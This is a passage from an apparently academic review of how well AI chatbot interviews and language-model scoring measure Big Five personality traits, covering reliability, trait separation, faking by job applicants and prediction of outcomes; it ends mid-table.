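Long interviews can also show how much people reveal about their personality when nobody asks about it. In the largest such study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Its script, taken from an existing sociological project, had 99 questions on subjects such as childhood, work, health and politics, and the interviewer added about 82 follow-ups of its own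 per person. Participants spoke almost 6,500 words on average.

The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer the 44-item Big Five Inventory as that person would, which they call simulating the person. The original analysis used GPT-4o, and a revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5.

Matšenas and colleagues mistakenly write that these simulations reached a correlation of .95 with people's Big Five scores. The .95 is how closely the participants' own scores matched when they retook the questionnaire two weeks later. The simulations reached .77 with GPT-4o and .83 with Claude Opus 5.5.

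Even .83 isn't comparable with the correlations in other studies, which show how well a method ranks people on one trait. Park and colleagues instead correlated each person's five simulated scores with their five real ones, then averaged the correlations over everyone. Most people describe themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a simulation gets a higher correlation if it reproduces the typical human profile. Here is an invented example in which a program makes the same guess for everybody.

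| Trait | Guess for everyone | A quiet person | An outgoing person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Agreeableness | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Neuroticism | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Correlation with the guess | | .83 | .52 |

The program can't tell these two people apart, yet its correlation with the quiet person's profile is .83. Similarly, simulations in the study that used only a person's age, gender, race and politics reached .73, so the interview added just .10.

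In their supplement, Park and colleagues also report the usual correlation, calculated across people for each trait. It averages .56 for the interview simulations, or .61 after correction for random error, compared with .86 for the participants' own retest. The simulated scores differed from people's actual scores by 0.57 points on average, compared with 0.65 for guessing the sample average and 0.30 for the participants' own second attempt.

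A correlation of .56 is still high for this field, and it comes from more than a thousand people. The interview was not designed to measure personality, so the result fits Li's finding. When Claude Opus 5.5 checked 200 of the transcripts, it found that people had directly stated their answer to only 2.6% of the Big Five items, but had stated or implied it for 53%. That share ranged from 29% of the openness items to 84% of the neuroticism items, evidently because people telling their life story say much more about how they cope than about whether they like art.

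The interviews may not need to last two hours. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, the profile correlation fell only from .83 to .80, keeping most of the improvement over demographics. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave .82, so the model was relying mostly on what people said and very little on how they said it.

The information could also come from questionnaires. Simulations that used people's answers to a survey of social attitudes, plus their Big Five answers for the other four traits, had a profile correlation of .82. Their average error was 0.49 points, smaller than that of the interview simulations. Combining the survey and the interview raised the profile correlation to .86. This favors using conversation to supplement questionnaires, although the simulations were meant to reproduce people's questionnaire answers, including any errors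 in them.

The study is also a better model for consent. Participants knew that the interviewer was an AI and that the researchers would use their answers to build simulations of them. They could withdraw their data for 25 years. Many talked openly, and one described years of untreated depression. They were paid volunteers with no job at stake, but their willingness shows that people can talk openly about themselves to a chatbot even when they know its purpose.

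None of this shows that the follow-up questions helped. The interviewer asked everyone follow-ups, and the higher correlation could equally come from the longer interview, speaking instead of typing, or the newer model.

### Fixed questions against follow-ups

No experiment has had the same people answer both fixed and adaptive questions, with the same model scoring both. The closest result comes from Su, Liu and Hu's one-hour interviews, in which follow-ups made almost no difference. But that study was small, and the open questions asked before the follow-ups may already have drawn out most of what people had to say.

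A proper test would need two equally good sets of questions. Each person would answer one set with adaptive follow-ups and the other without, and the researchers would vary which set and which version came first. Whenever the adaptive version allowed a follow-up, the fixed version would include another scripted question, so that people wrote about the same amount in both. Otherwise, any advantage of the adaptive version could come from the extra text. Ratings by people who know the participants would be a useful second benchmark, because follow-ups might bring out information that questionnaire answers don't reflect.

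Having the same people do both also means the study needs far fewer participants. Suppose that follow-ups raise the correlation with the questionnaire from .35 to .45 for a trait, and that the two conversation scores correlate .60 with each other. The study would need about 500 people for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, compared with about 2,200 in total if a separate group did each version.

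Researchers could use Park and colleagues' existing transcripts to test whether follow-ups improve the scores. They could make two versions of each transcript, one without the answers to follow-ups and one with the same amount of text cut from the answers to scripted questions, and compare the resulting scores. The test would be imperfect because people who expect a follow-up may give a shorter first answer. If follow-ups add nothing, fixed questions would be better because everyone would take the same test.

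## Whether the scores are repeatable and keep the five traits apart

A personality score is of little use if the same person would get a very different one next week, or if a high score for conscientiousness mostly means that the scorer liked the person. Questionnaires avoid both problems fairly well. On the BFI-2, students' scores correlated .80 with their scores eight weeks later, and scores for different traits correlated at only about .21. Conversation scores are reasonably repeatable in the few studies that measured this, but they are much worse at keeping the traits apart.

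### Four ways to repeat a measurement

Suppose a chatbot interviews a shop manager and gives her 72 for extraversion. A researcher could check this score in four ways. Having the same model score the transcript again detects only randomness in the scoring. Comparing scores from two halves of the transcript also detects the effect of which stories she happened to tell. Interviewing her again a few weeks later also detects the effects of her mood on the day and any new follow-up questions. Having a different model score the transcript shows how much the score depends on the choice of model.

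Researchers have tried all four, though not equally often. Scoring the same text again is the easiest, and language models do well at it. When Zhu and colleagues had the same interviews scored three times, reliability was at least .81 for every trait. Peters and Matz (2023), in an early version of their Facebook study, also asked for each rating three times and found high agreement. But this test is easy to pass, since even a program that measured extraversion by counting exclamation marks would give the same scores every time.

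Changing the model makes more of a difference. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven language models score people's video diaries and written streams of thought. The models' results differed, and the average of all seven agreed best with people's self-ratings, presumably because some of the errors canceled out. An employer who switches models halfway through a hiring round may therefore rank later applicants by a different standard. Changing the model that conducts the interview could matter even more, because the questions would change too.

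A fifth test would be to change the questions. *Beyond personality tests*, Master-HR's commentary on Fan's study, points out that little evidence shows that different sets of questions give the same person consistent scores. Master-HR sells personality questionnaires, so it has a reason to find fault with chatbots, but it is right about this. The finding that questions about jobs work about as well as questions about personality doesn't settle the matter, because two sets of scores can be equally good on average and still disagree about a particular person.

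### Correcting for half a conversation

Scoring two halves of a transcript understates the reliability of the whole, because each half contains less evidence. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this:

*r*(whole) = 2*r*(half) / (1 + *r*(half)),

where *r*(half) is the correlation between the two sets of half-scores. Suppose a researcher scores everyone's answers to the odd-numbered questions separately from their answers to the even-numbered ones, and the two extraversion scores correlate .60. The estimated reliability of the full conversation is 1.20 / 1.60, or .75.

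The formula also works for other lengths. If a conversation has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long should have a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

This is the formula for alpha with conversations in place of items. Raising the reliability from .75 to .90 would take a conversation three times as long, 75 minutes instead of 25. That assumes later answers contain as much evidence as earlier ones, which was not true of the Prisoner's Dilemma games, where more rounds didn't improve the scores.

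High agreement between halves can also be misleading. Someone who writes cheerful sentences in one half probably does so in the other. If the scorer mistakes cheerful writing for extraversion, the halves will agree very well even though the score is wrong.

### Fan's test of the Juji chatbot

Few studies have checked reliability as thoroughly as the one by Fan and colleagues. It began when Fan caught up with a college friend who had co-founded Juji. In an interview with Auburn University, Fan recalls asking the friend what evidence the company had that its chatbot measured personality. The friend answered "Not much," so Fan offered to test it.

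The researchers trained the model that predicts questionnaire scores from the chats on data from over a thousand of the 1,444 undergraduates. The model used the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. For another 407 students, the researchers obtained grade averages from the registrar and asked friends each student had nominated to rate how well that student had adjusted to college. A separate group of 61 students provided retest data.

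The machine scores had acceptable reliability overall for the five traits and their facets. According to Master-HR, split-half reliabilities for the facets were somewhat lower than the questionnaire's, and retest reliabilities were about the same as the split-half ones. This is encouraging, because people's moods and the course of the conversation can differ more between two interviews than between two halves of one. If retesting lowers reliability no further, these differences probably matter less than how much people say. But 61 people are too few to be sure. If the retest correlation for a trait were .70, its 95% confidence interval would run from .54 to .81. Students may also have told the same stories twice, which would raise the correlation.

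On one measure, alpha, the machine's trait scores were somewhat more consistent than the questionnaire's. The researchers calculated it by treating the facets of each trait as if they were questionnaire items. The higher alpha may reflect a problem with the machine's scores. If a general impression of the person affects every facet score, the facets will agree with each other more than they should, which raises alpha.

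The same doubt applies to the factor structure. Using factor analysis, Fan and colleagues found that the machine's facet scores largely fall into the same five groups as the questionnaire's. Most fit measures for the five-group structure missed the usual thresholds, though the researchers consider this acceptable given how complex personality is. But a model trained to predict each questionnaire score will reproduce some of the questionnaire's structure almost automatically. If orderliness and self-discipline are correlated in the training data, the model will learn similar weights for both.

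### Agreement of .48, overlap of .35

Among the students not in the training data, machine and questionnaire scores for the same trait correlated .48 on average. That is about as high as in the later studies of targeted chatbots, and it comes from many more people than the 33 in the study by Matšenas and colleagues. But the machine's scores for different traits correlated .35 with each other. A student's machine score for extraversion was therefore only somewhat more closely related to the student's own extraversion rating than to the machine's score for another trait.

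If all five machine scores correlated .35 with each other, with neuroticism reversed, a single general dimension would account for 48% of their variation, compared with 20% if the scores were unrelated. Random error can't explain the overlap, because it also lowers correlations between traits, as the attenuation formula shows.

Part of the overlap comes from the method of prediction. Suppose the only useful feature in the transcripts were the number of friendly words. The model would multiply that number by one weight to predict extraversion and by another to predict agreeableness. The two predictions would correlate perfectly, even if the traits were almost unrelated. Real models use many features, which lowers the correlation, but predictions for different traits can still depend on the same few strongly predictive features.

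The interview questions may have made this worse. PsyPost's *Understanding ourselves through AI* (2024) reports that the chatbot used its default questions, which were not designed to probe personality traits. It adds that the participants were mostly young women, so the results may not hold for other groups.

The machine scores weakly predicted grades and friends' ratings of adjustment, about as well as the questionnaire scores did. In some analyses, adding them to the questionnaire scores improved the prediction, which is surprising because the model was trained only to match the questionnaire. The text must contain something related to these outcomes that the students' own ratings lack. It could be personality or, for grades, simply the ability to write.

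### The multitrait-multimethod table

Psychologists have a standard way to check both whether different methods agree and whether different traits stay separate. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations into one multitrait-multimethod table. Two traits and two methods give four scores per person and six correlations, which fall into a few types.

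Suppose a questionnaire and a chatbot each measure extraversion and conscientiousness. The two traits correlate .20, and every score correlates .70 with the trait it is meant to measure. Now suppose the scorer also forms a general impression of each person, unrelated to either trait, and gives likeable people extra points for both. This impression adds half as much variance as the scores already had.

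| Pair of scores | No general impression | Impression affects chat scores | Same impression affects both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | .49 | .40 | .66 |
| Different traits, different methods | .10 | .08 | .40 |
| Different traits, both from the questionnaire | .10 | .10 | .40 |
| Different traits, both from the chat | .10 | .40 | .40 |

In the first column, scores for the same trait agree and the other correlations are close to zero, as a researcher would hope. In the second column, the chatbot's scores for the two traits correlate as highly with each other as with the questionnaire scores for the same traits. The first row alone shows only a modest drop in agreement and doesn't reveal this larger problem.

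The third column is more misleading. A person who likes to make a good impression may rate themselves generously on the questionnaire and also tell the chatbot flattering stories. Agreement between the methods then rises from .49 to .66, although neither measures the traits any better. The problem can be detected because the values in the other three rows rise too.

Researchers often reduce such a table to four indices. The convergence index, C1, is the average correlation for the same trait across methods. The first discrimination index, D1, is C1 minus the average correlation between different traits across methods. The second, D2, is C1 minus the average correlation between different traits within the same method. Method variance is the average correlation between different traits within the same method minus the average correlation between different traits across methods.

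In the invented example, D2 is .39 without an impression and falls to .15 when the impression affects only the chat. Method variance rises from 0 to .17 in that case, but it is 0 again when the same impression affects both methods. The index detects only biases that the methods don't share, so its value depends heavily on what counts as a separate method.

### A job interview by chatbot

*Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, by Ashley Sylvara and colleagues, applies these indices to a chatbot designed for hiring. The researchers had a Juji chatbot ask Heimann's 15 interview questions in writing. The chatbot repeated the question if people asked for clarification, and it never asked for more detail. The final samples were 130 students and 88 working adults. Both groups also filled in the BFI-2, which the researchers reworded for the working adults so that every item was about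 behavior at work.

Three people then rated every answer from 1 to 5, using descriptions of low, average and high behavior. Two programs also rated the answers. The first was a model trained to predict the human ratings from the numbers that DistilBERT, a small language model, produced for each text. The second was Llama 3.1, a larger language model from Meta, which was given no training examples but had the question, the answer and the descriptions the human raters used.

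Over the whole interview, the students typed about 690 words and the workers about 740, less than a third of the roughly 2,500 words that participants spoke in Heimann's interviews. Some of those spoken words were filler, and Heimann's participants had more reason to make an effort because they were practicing for real applications and got feedback.

People also had trouble scoring the shorter answers. Human ratings of the spoken interviews correlated with self-ratings at .34 on average. For the typed interviews, the average was .23 among students and .17 among workers, and the correlation for the workers' conscientiousness was zero. The problem therefore seems to start with the answers, before any program scores them. The samples also differed in country, age and questionnaire, so typing may not be the only cause.

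Sylvara and colleagues treat the questionnaire, the human ratings, DistilBERT and Llama as four methods and report these indices:

| Index | Students | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| C1 (same trait, different methods) | .404 | .427 |
| D1 (C1 minus different traits, different methods) | .196 | .110 |
| D2 (C1 minus different traits, same method) | .055 | −.134 |
| Method variance | .142 | .245 |

Recalculating the indices from the published correlations gives the same values, apart from rounding. The paper's text is less reliable than its tables. It swaps the abbreviations HTMM (heterotrait-monomethod, different traits measured by the same method) and HTHM (heterotrait-heteromethod, different traits measured by different methods), so its definitions of D1 and D2 contradict themselves. It also gives a single D2 value of −.074, which matches neither sample, and concludes that the method had a stronger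 effect than the trait, which by D2 is true of the workers but not of the students.

### Four methods or two

In both samples, C1 is well above the method variance, which Sylvara and colleagues count in the scores' favor. But three of their four methods score the same transcript in different ways. The average same-trait correlations show how much this matters.

| Pair of methods | Students | Workers |
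|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and human raters | .23 | .17 |
| Questionnaire and DistilBERT | .14 | .04 |
| Questionnaire and Llama | .20 | .22 |
| Human raters and DistilBERT | .55 | .66 |
| Human raters and Llama | .68 | .73 |
| DistilBERT and Llama | .62 | .74 |

The first three rows compare the chat with measures outside it, and the correlations are low. The last three rows compare scorers of the same text, and the correlations are higher. C1 is around .4 only because it averages the two sets of rows. The raters and both programs may all give higher scores to a long, charming answer, and the index counts that as agreement about the trait.

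Using only the questionnaire and Llama gives a much less favorable result. C1 falls to .20 for students and .22 for workers, while method variance rises to .17 and .37. D2 is negative in both samples (−.08 and −.31). By this calculation, the method used to obtain a score mattered more than the trait it measured.

The results still support Llama as a substitute for human raters, because it agreed closely with them without any training and separated the traits almost as well. Among students, Llama's scores for different traits correlated .31 on average, compared with .27 for the human raters, .26 for the students' own questionnaire scores and .55 for DistilBERT. DistilBERT's scores also varied little. Their standard deviations for the students were between 0.14 and 0.20 points, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the human ratings it was trained to predict. A model that finds little usable evidence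 gives everyone a score close to the average, and the small differences that remain may come mostly from general qualities of the writing.

Scores for different traits overlapped more among the workers on all of the measures, including their self-ratings. The workers' questionnaire scores for different traits correlated .56 on average. Agreeableness and conscientiousness correlated .82, so workers who rated themselves as kind usually rated themselves as dependable too. Llama's scores for different traits correlated slightly less, at .49 on average. The "at work" rewording may have contributed to the overlap, because it probably makes people think about whether they are good employees in general. Whatever the reason, the overlap made this questionnaire a poor standard for judging whether the chatbot could tell the five traits apart.

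Llama's agreeableness score for the workers only weakly separated agreeableness from the other traits. It correlated a respectable .40 with self-rated agreeableness, but also .41 with emotional stability, .34 with extraversion, .30 with conscientiousness and .22 with openness. An employer who used it to find cooperative people would also be selecting people who think well of themselves.

The comparison of DistilBERT and Llama also tests how much scores change when the model changes. Even at the workers' correlation of .74, the same person's two scores would typically differ by about 0.7 standard deviations once both sets were on the same scale. Scores from two versions of one company's model might agree better than scores from two such different programs.

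### One hundred and twenty tests of added prediction

Sylvara and colleagues then tested whether the machine scores improve predictions made from the questionnaire. They predicted six outcomes: voluntary helpful behavior at work, harmful behavior at work, job performance, job satisfaction, well-being and stress. For each trait and outcome, they ran a regression with the questionnaire score, then added the DistilBERT score or the Llama score. With five traits, six outcomes, two programs and two samples, this made 120 tests.

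Twenty of the tests were significant, 3 among the students and 17 among the workers. If the machine scores were useless, about three in each sample would be significant by chance, so the students' results give no reason to think that the chatbot added anything. The workers' total is far higher than that, but the tests are not independent. The machine scores for different traits overlap heavily, and so do some of the outcomes, so one general impression that happened to be related to job attitudes could produce many significant results.

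The largest improvement was in predicting workers' voluntary helpful behavior, where adding DistilBERT's agreeableness score explained a further 10% of the variance (p = .003). This result would not be significant after a strict correction for 120 tests, which requires a p-value below .0004. No machine score significantly improved the prediction of job performance in either sample.

Two results appeared in both samples, in the same direction. People with higher agreeableness scores from Llama reported more helpful behavior, and people with higher conscientiousness scores from DistilBERT reported less stress. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such repetition on average, so these are the most believable of the 20 results.

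A score can significantly improve a prediction without measuring the trait correctly. Workers with higher DistilBERT scores for agreeableness reported *more* harmful behavior, such as ignoring a colleague, once the analysis accounted for their self-rated agreeableness. A measure of agreeableness should predict the opposite. Perhaps people who write openly about conflicts also admit to more bad behavior.

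Participants reported all six outcomes themselves, in the same sitting. This favors the questionnaire, because people tend to describe themselves consistently from one form to the next, so any improvement in prediction from a machine score is more impressive. But Heimann's interviews, which used nearly the same questions, were used to predict supervisors' ratings, which provide much better evidence.

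### Chatbot, essay and scale

Typed essays could provide the same kind of evidence as a chat, without a chatbot. *Beyond Scales and Essays* compares the two. Its 189 participants, recruited online, provided data at two points in time through a chatbot interview, short essay questions and an ordinary rating scale. A program inferred trait scores from the interview and the essays, and a multitrait-multimethod analysis then separated the variation due to people, traits and methods.

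Scores from both kinds of text agreed well with the rating scale but didn't separate the traits as well as they should. The overlap is similar when a program infers personality from text that wasn't written in answer to questions, so the chat format doesn't seem to be the main cause, though it doesn't fix the problem either.

The chatbot scores did improve predictions of people's self-rated health and job performance beyond what the rating scale and essays could do together. The job performance result conflicts with the study by Sylvara and colleagues, where none of the 20 tests for that outcome was significant. Either result could be due to chance because the samples were so small.

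The study also has preliminary evidence that agreement between the chatbot and rating-scale scores may depend on how easily people could concentrate during the interview. If so, reliability depends partly on where someone takes the test. An applicant chatting on a phone in a noisy kitchen may get a less accurate score than one at a quiet desk, and the scoring model has no information about their surroundings.

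### What overlap does to a personality profile

Poor separation matters most when people compare their own traits. A career counselor might want to tell a student that she is more conscientious than extraverted, which depends on the difference between two scores. If both scores have reliability *r* and correlate *c* with each other, and both are equally spread out, the reliability of the difference is

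(*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

If two trait scores each have a reliability of .75 and correlate at .21, the typical figure for the BFI-2, the difference between them has a reliability of .68. That reliability falls to .62 at the correlation of .35 that Fan and colleagues found, to .44 at DistilBERT's .55 for the students, and to zero at its .75 for the workers. All five scores could therefore be acceptably reliable separately while the shape of the profile was mostly noise.

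Sylvara and colleagues don't report the reliabilities needed to do this calculation with real values. According to the note under their correlation table, the reliabilities are on the diagonal, but the diagonal contains only dashes.

### Attempts to separate the traits better

One remedy is to score each trait using only the answers about it. When Liu did this, the traits became much more distinct, but reliability was mixed. Some loss of reliability is hard to avoid when the model uses less text. If a full transcript gives a reliability of .80 and the model uses only a fifth of it (*k* = 0.2), the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of .44. The actual loss should be smaller, because answers about a trait ought to contain more evidence of it than the rest of the transcript. A longer interview could make up for some of the loss.

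Restricting the text the scorer sees also doesn't remove everything the answers have in common. Llama scored each job interview answer separately, so a charming story about teamwork couldn't directly raise the score for an answer about deadlines, but its scores for different traits still overlapped. The same person wrote all 15 answers, and someone who types ten words each time gives the scorer little reason to give a high score on any trait. Sylvara and colleagues recommend asking follow-up questions when people give short answers, which might reduce this problem more than a better scorer would.

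Prompted language models are another option. Li found that they separated the traits better overall than trained prediction models did, and Llama's advantage over DistilBERT fits that result. A prompted model doesn't learn its weights from questionnaire scores, so it is less likely to use the same few features for every trait. A general impression can still influence its ratings, as it does people's.

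A more detailed prompt might help it resist. Yan, Sylvara and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Auto-Scoring with Large Language Models Using a Realistic Accuracy Model*, had language models look for specific behavioral cues before scoring, following Funder's account of how people judge each other. They tried this on 218 job interviews and 303 interviews about people's lives. For the job interviews, scores from the new prompt agreed better with human ratings than scores from a plain one. For the life interviews, the two prompts did about equally well. The cues the models picked out overlapped moderately with those human raters had marked.

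Closer agreement with human raters doesn't guarantee better separation of the traits, since the raters may share the same general impression. The prompt may have worked better for job interviews because each question targets one trait, which makes the relevant cues easier to identify. A life story can contain evidence of all five traits in a single paragraph.

Sun, Roberts and Drasgow (2024) built a chatbot that adaptively asks about topics chosen to match the Big Five, so the text is already organized by trait when the program analyzes it. They report significant improvements in several kinds of validity over existing tools. But they changed both the interview and the scoring, so it is hard to know which change helped.

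If a likeable person gets ten extra points on every trait, subtracting each person's own average (with neuroticism reversed) would remove the bonus without new interviews. But the five scores would then add up to the same total for everyone, so a high score on one trait would force the others down. If the scores are equally spread out, the correlations between them must average −.25, however the traits are actually related. A counselor could still use such scores to see which of a student's traits stands out, but an employer comparing two applicants could no longer tell whether one was more conscientious or just less sociable.

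## Whether conversation scores resist faking and predict outcomes

Most participants in the studies so far were volunteers with little to gain from looking good. Job applicants have more to gain, so they are a harder test of any personality measure. An applicant for a bookkeeping job can rate "Shirk my duties" as very inaccurate whether or not it is, and can also take credit in a chatbot conversation for meeting a deadline that a colleague met.

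Faking raises questionnaire scores moderately. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026), an overview by a test developer, puts the effect at about 0.44 standard deviations for extraversion and 0.59 for conscientiousness. An average applicant would therefore score at about the 72nd percentile of honest people for conscientiousness. People told to fake in experiments inflate their scores only a little more. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* cites a meta-analysis with effects between 0.48 and 0.65 for the Big Five.

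An applicant who exaggerates a lot on a questionnaire can rank above a more conscientious one who answers honestly. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and employers could ignore the exaggeration. ITB Academic Tests reports that exaggeration does change rankings, and that questionnaires predict outcomes less well when the stakes are high, though they still predict them to some extent.

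### Forty-five candidates at a bank

Dukanovic and Krpan tested a chatbot on 159 people in Serbia and Montenegro, of whom 45 were applying for one of two positions at a bank and 114 were professionals who weren't applying for a job. Everyone first filled in a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and a 13-item social desirability scale, which counts how often people claim improbable virtues. The chatbot, based on GPT-4, then asked them one open question for each of 15 facets and followed up if an answer was irrelevant or too short.

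The two groups differed in more than their reasons to look good. The candidates were about six years older on average and had less education. To make the groups comparable, Dukanovic and Krpan used propensity score matching. A propensity score is the estimated probability that someone belongs to one group, given their characteristics. Logistic regression, the usual way to estimate it, gives

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*b₀* + *b₁x₁* + … + *bₖxₖ*)),

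where the *x*'s here are age, gender, education and job level. The researchers paired each candidate with a non-candidate who had nearly the same *p*, and dropped anyone without a close match. This left 33 pairs, whose average ages differed by about a month.

Matching balances only the characteristics that go into the score. Every candidate came from the same bank, while most of the non-candidates worked elsewhere. People who apply for new jobs may actually be more outgoing than people who don't. Many of the non-candidates took part through their employers' HR managers, so they may have wanted to look good too, which would make faking look smaller than it was.

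The table shows how well the conversation scores agreed with the questionnaire scores among all 159 people, and how consistent the three facet scores for each trait were. It also shows how much higher or lower the candidates scored on the questionnaire in the matched sample.

| Trait | Correlation with questionnaire | Alpha of conversation score | Candidates' difference on questionnaire (1–5 scale) |
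|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .45 | .67 | +0.46 |
| Extraversion | .44 | .80 | +0.61 |
| Openness | .36 | .64 | +0.45 |
| Agreeableness | .26 | .58 | +0.65 |
| Neuroticism | .09 | .85 | −0.22 |

The first two correlations are similar to those from other targeted chatbots. Agreeableness did worse, and the chatbot's score for it correlated more highly with questionnaire extraversion (.34) than with questionnaire agreeableness. Neuroticism failed completely. (The paper's text gives its correlation as −.099, but in the paper's table that figure is the correlation between chatbot neuroticism and questionnaire extraversion.) Yet neuroticism also had the highest alpha, so the chatbot's three facet scores correlated with each other but measured something other than what the questionnaire measured. Perhaps people who would admit to worrying on a form won't describe their low moods to a recruitment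 company's chatbot.

### Less affected by social desirability

The candidates scored 4.6 points higher than their matches on the 13-item social desirability scale. They also described themselves on the questionnaire as significantly more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, though not significantly less neurotic. (The standard error printed for openness must be a mistake, because it is larger than the difference.) The two groups' conversation scores did not differ significantly on any trait, with p-values from .304 to .997. Dukanovic and Krpan conclude that the chatbot is resistant to social desirability bias.

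The results don't fully support this conclusion. A significant difference on one measure and a non-significant one on the other don't show that the two measures differ. The right test, which Dukanovic and Krpan don't report, would put both scores on the same scale, subtract each person's conversation score from their questionnaire score, and check whether that gap is larger among candidates.

The sample was also small. Suppose faking raised the candidates' true level on whatever the chatbot measures by 0.6 standard deviations. Random error spreads scores out, so the observed difference would shrink to 0.6 times the square root of the reliability, which is 0.49 when the reliability is .67. A study with 33 people in each group has only about a 50% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Missing a difference that large on all five traits would be less likely, by an amount that depends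 on how strongly the scores are correlated.

The instructions may also have left candidates with little reason to embellish the chat. The organizers told them that a consultant would write reports based on their traits as "measured by psychometric tests", so a candidate could reasonably have thought that only the questionnaire counted.

### Education and job level

The conversation scores also did not significantly predict either career outcome: education, in three levels, or job level, meaning whether someone held a management or executive position. Adding all five conversation scores to the questionnaire scores did not improve the prediction of job level (p = .96). Among the questionnaire scores, conscientiousness predicted a higher level of education. Dukanovic and Krpan write that the questionnaire consistently outperformed the chatbot on both outcomes, but no questionnaire score significantly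 predicted job level either.

These outcomes were hard for any personality measure to predict. Correlations between single traits and educational attainment are mostly below .10, and a study of 159 people has only about a 24% chance of detecting a correlation of .10. None of the 45 candidates held a management or executive position, so they provided almost no information about job level. Education was also complete before the assessment, so the scores could not have forecast it.

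In one apparent success, women scored higher than men on conscientiousness and neuroticism in the chat, which matches earlier questionnaire research. But past-tense verbs in Serbian and Montenegrin usually reveal the speaker's gender, so the language model's scores may reflect a stereotype.

### Resistance or noise

Resistance to faking is useful only if a score measures something. Scores assigned to applicants at random would be impossible to fake, but like the chatbot's scores, they would not differ between candidates and others or predict outcomes.

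By this standard, the neuroticism result is not evidence that conversation scores resist faking. The results for conscientiousness and extraversion are more informative, because those conversation scores correlated at about .45 with the questionnaire and so contain information about how people see themselves. If candidates had inflated their stories as much as their ratings, some of that inflation should have appeared in these scores.

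Coarse scoring could also hide faking. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) reports that nine language models rating answers to behavioral interview questions used a five-point scale as if it had about two points. If nearly every decent answer gets a 4, an embellished answer can't score much higher than an honest one.

An experiment could distinguish these explanations. *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring* illustrates the usual design. People first filled in an extraversion scale normally. Two days later, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group was told to imagine getting a very attractive job offer after a year of unemployment, and to fake high extraversion to get the job. Another was given a very unattractive offer and told to fake low extraversion. A control group answered normally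 again.

To test a chatbot, researchers would have every participant complete the chat and the questionnaire on both days, and ask friends to rate each participant's personality. The pattern of conversation scores should then depend on what kind of measure the chatbot is.

| | Resistant | Noisy | Easy to fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average when people fake | Unchanged | Nearly unchanged | Higher |
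| Correlation between two honest chats | High | Low | High |
| Correlation between an honest chat and a faked one | High | Low | Lower than between honest chats |
| Agreement with friends' ratings when people fake | Unchanged | Low, as before | Lower than before |

Only the first row resembles what Dukanovic and Krpan measured, and that row can't distinguish between the first two columns. No published experiment appears to have tested a personality chatbot in this way.

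### Ten euros for cooperation

The closest experiment used written self-descriptions. Kecht, Kurschilgen and Strobel, in *Revival of the Cover Letter?* (2022), began by measuring how people behaved when cooperation cost them money. Groups of four German-speaking students played a public goods game, in which each player had 20 points to keep or put into a shared project. A player who contributed *g* earned

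20 − *g* + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four players).

If everyone contributed everything, each earned 32 points, but someone who kept everything while the other three contributed fully earned 44. The students then wrote a self-description about as long as a cover letter and filled in a 10-item Big Five questionnaire. Before these two tasks, the researchers told about a quarter of the students that a committee would use the results and one other test to pick the most cooperative 40%, who would each get €10.

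Kecht and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier on the students without the bonus to predict who had contributed more than the median. One set used the questionnaire answers, and the other used counts of different types of words in the self-descriptions. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of cooperative and uncooperative people whom a classifier identified correctly, so guessing scores .50.

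| Balanced accuracy of the six classifiers | No bonus (217 students) | Bonus for seeming cooperative (79 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | .53 to .63 | .46 to .57 |
| Questionnaire | .52 to .63 | .31 to .45 |

When a bonus was at stake, the questionnaire did worse than guessing. One classifier labeled 39 of the 54 less cooperative students as cooperative, but only 9 of the 25 more cooperative ones. The people who had contributed least apparently exaggerated most. The self-descriptions did significantly better than the questionnaire for three of the six kinds of classifier, which Kecht and colleagues take as a sign that text is less vulnerable to faking.

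But the self-descriptions beat the questionnaire only because the questionnaire did worse than chance. None of the text classifiers did significantly better than chance once the bonus was on offer, and they may never have worked. Word counts unrelated to cooperation would look just as resistant to faking. The researchers tested 97 word categories and kept the nine that were related to cooperation at the 10% significance level, but chance alone would produce about ten. They also chose the categories using all the students without the bonus, including those they then tested the classifiers on, which makes the first column look better than it should.

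A language model that read the full self-descriptions did somewhat better at a different task, recognizing which students had been offered the bonus. It almost never flagged a student who hadn't been offered it, but it identified only 6 to 31% of those who had, so if it were used to screen job applications, it would miss most people with a reason to exaggerate.

### Faking to an interviewer

Experiments with human interviewers show that people can fake their personality in conversation. In *Assessing personality with a structured employment interview*, Van Iddekinge, Raymark and Roth (2005) gave people mock interviews about facets of agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. They told some to answer honestly and others to answer like a job applicant. Ratings were 0.54 standard deviations higher for those answering like applicants than for those told to be honest, about the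 same as the effect of faking on questionnaires. Van Iddekinge and colleagues, like Heimann and colleagues, nonetheless argue that the mental effort of an interview could limit faking.

Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018), in *Tell me sweet little lies*, found a much larger effect. They interviewed 111 students twice, once with instructions to be honest and once as if applying. The average rating rose from 3.20 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. Ratings varied little between students, so this was a rise of about 1.5 standard deviations. Different interviewers conducted the two interviews, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the interviewers' behavior.

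The effect on prediction was more surprising. The next table shows how the interview ratings correlated with three outcomes.

| Outcome | Honest interview | Applicant interview |
|---|---|---|
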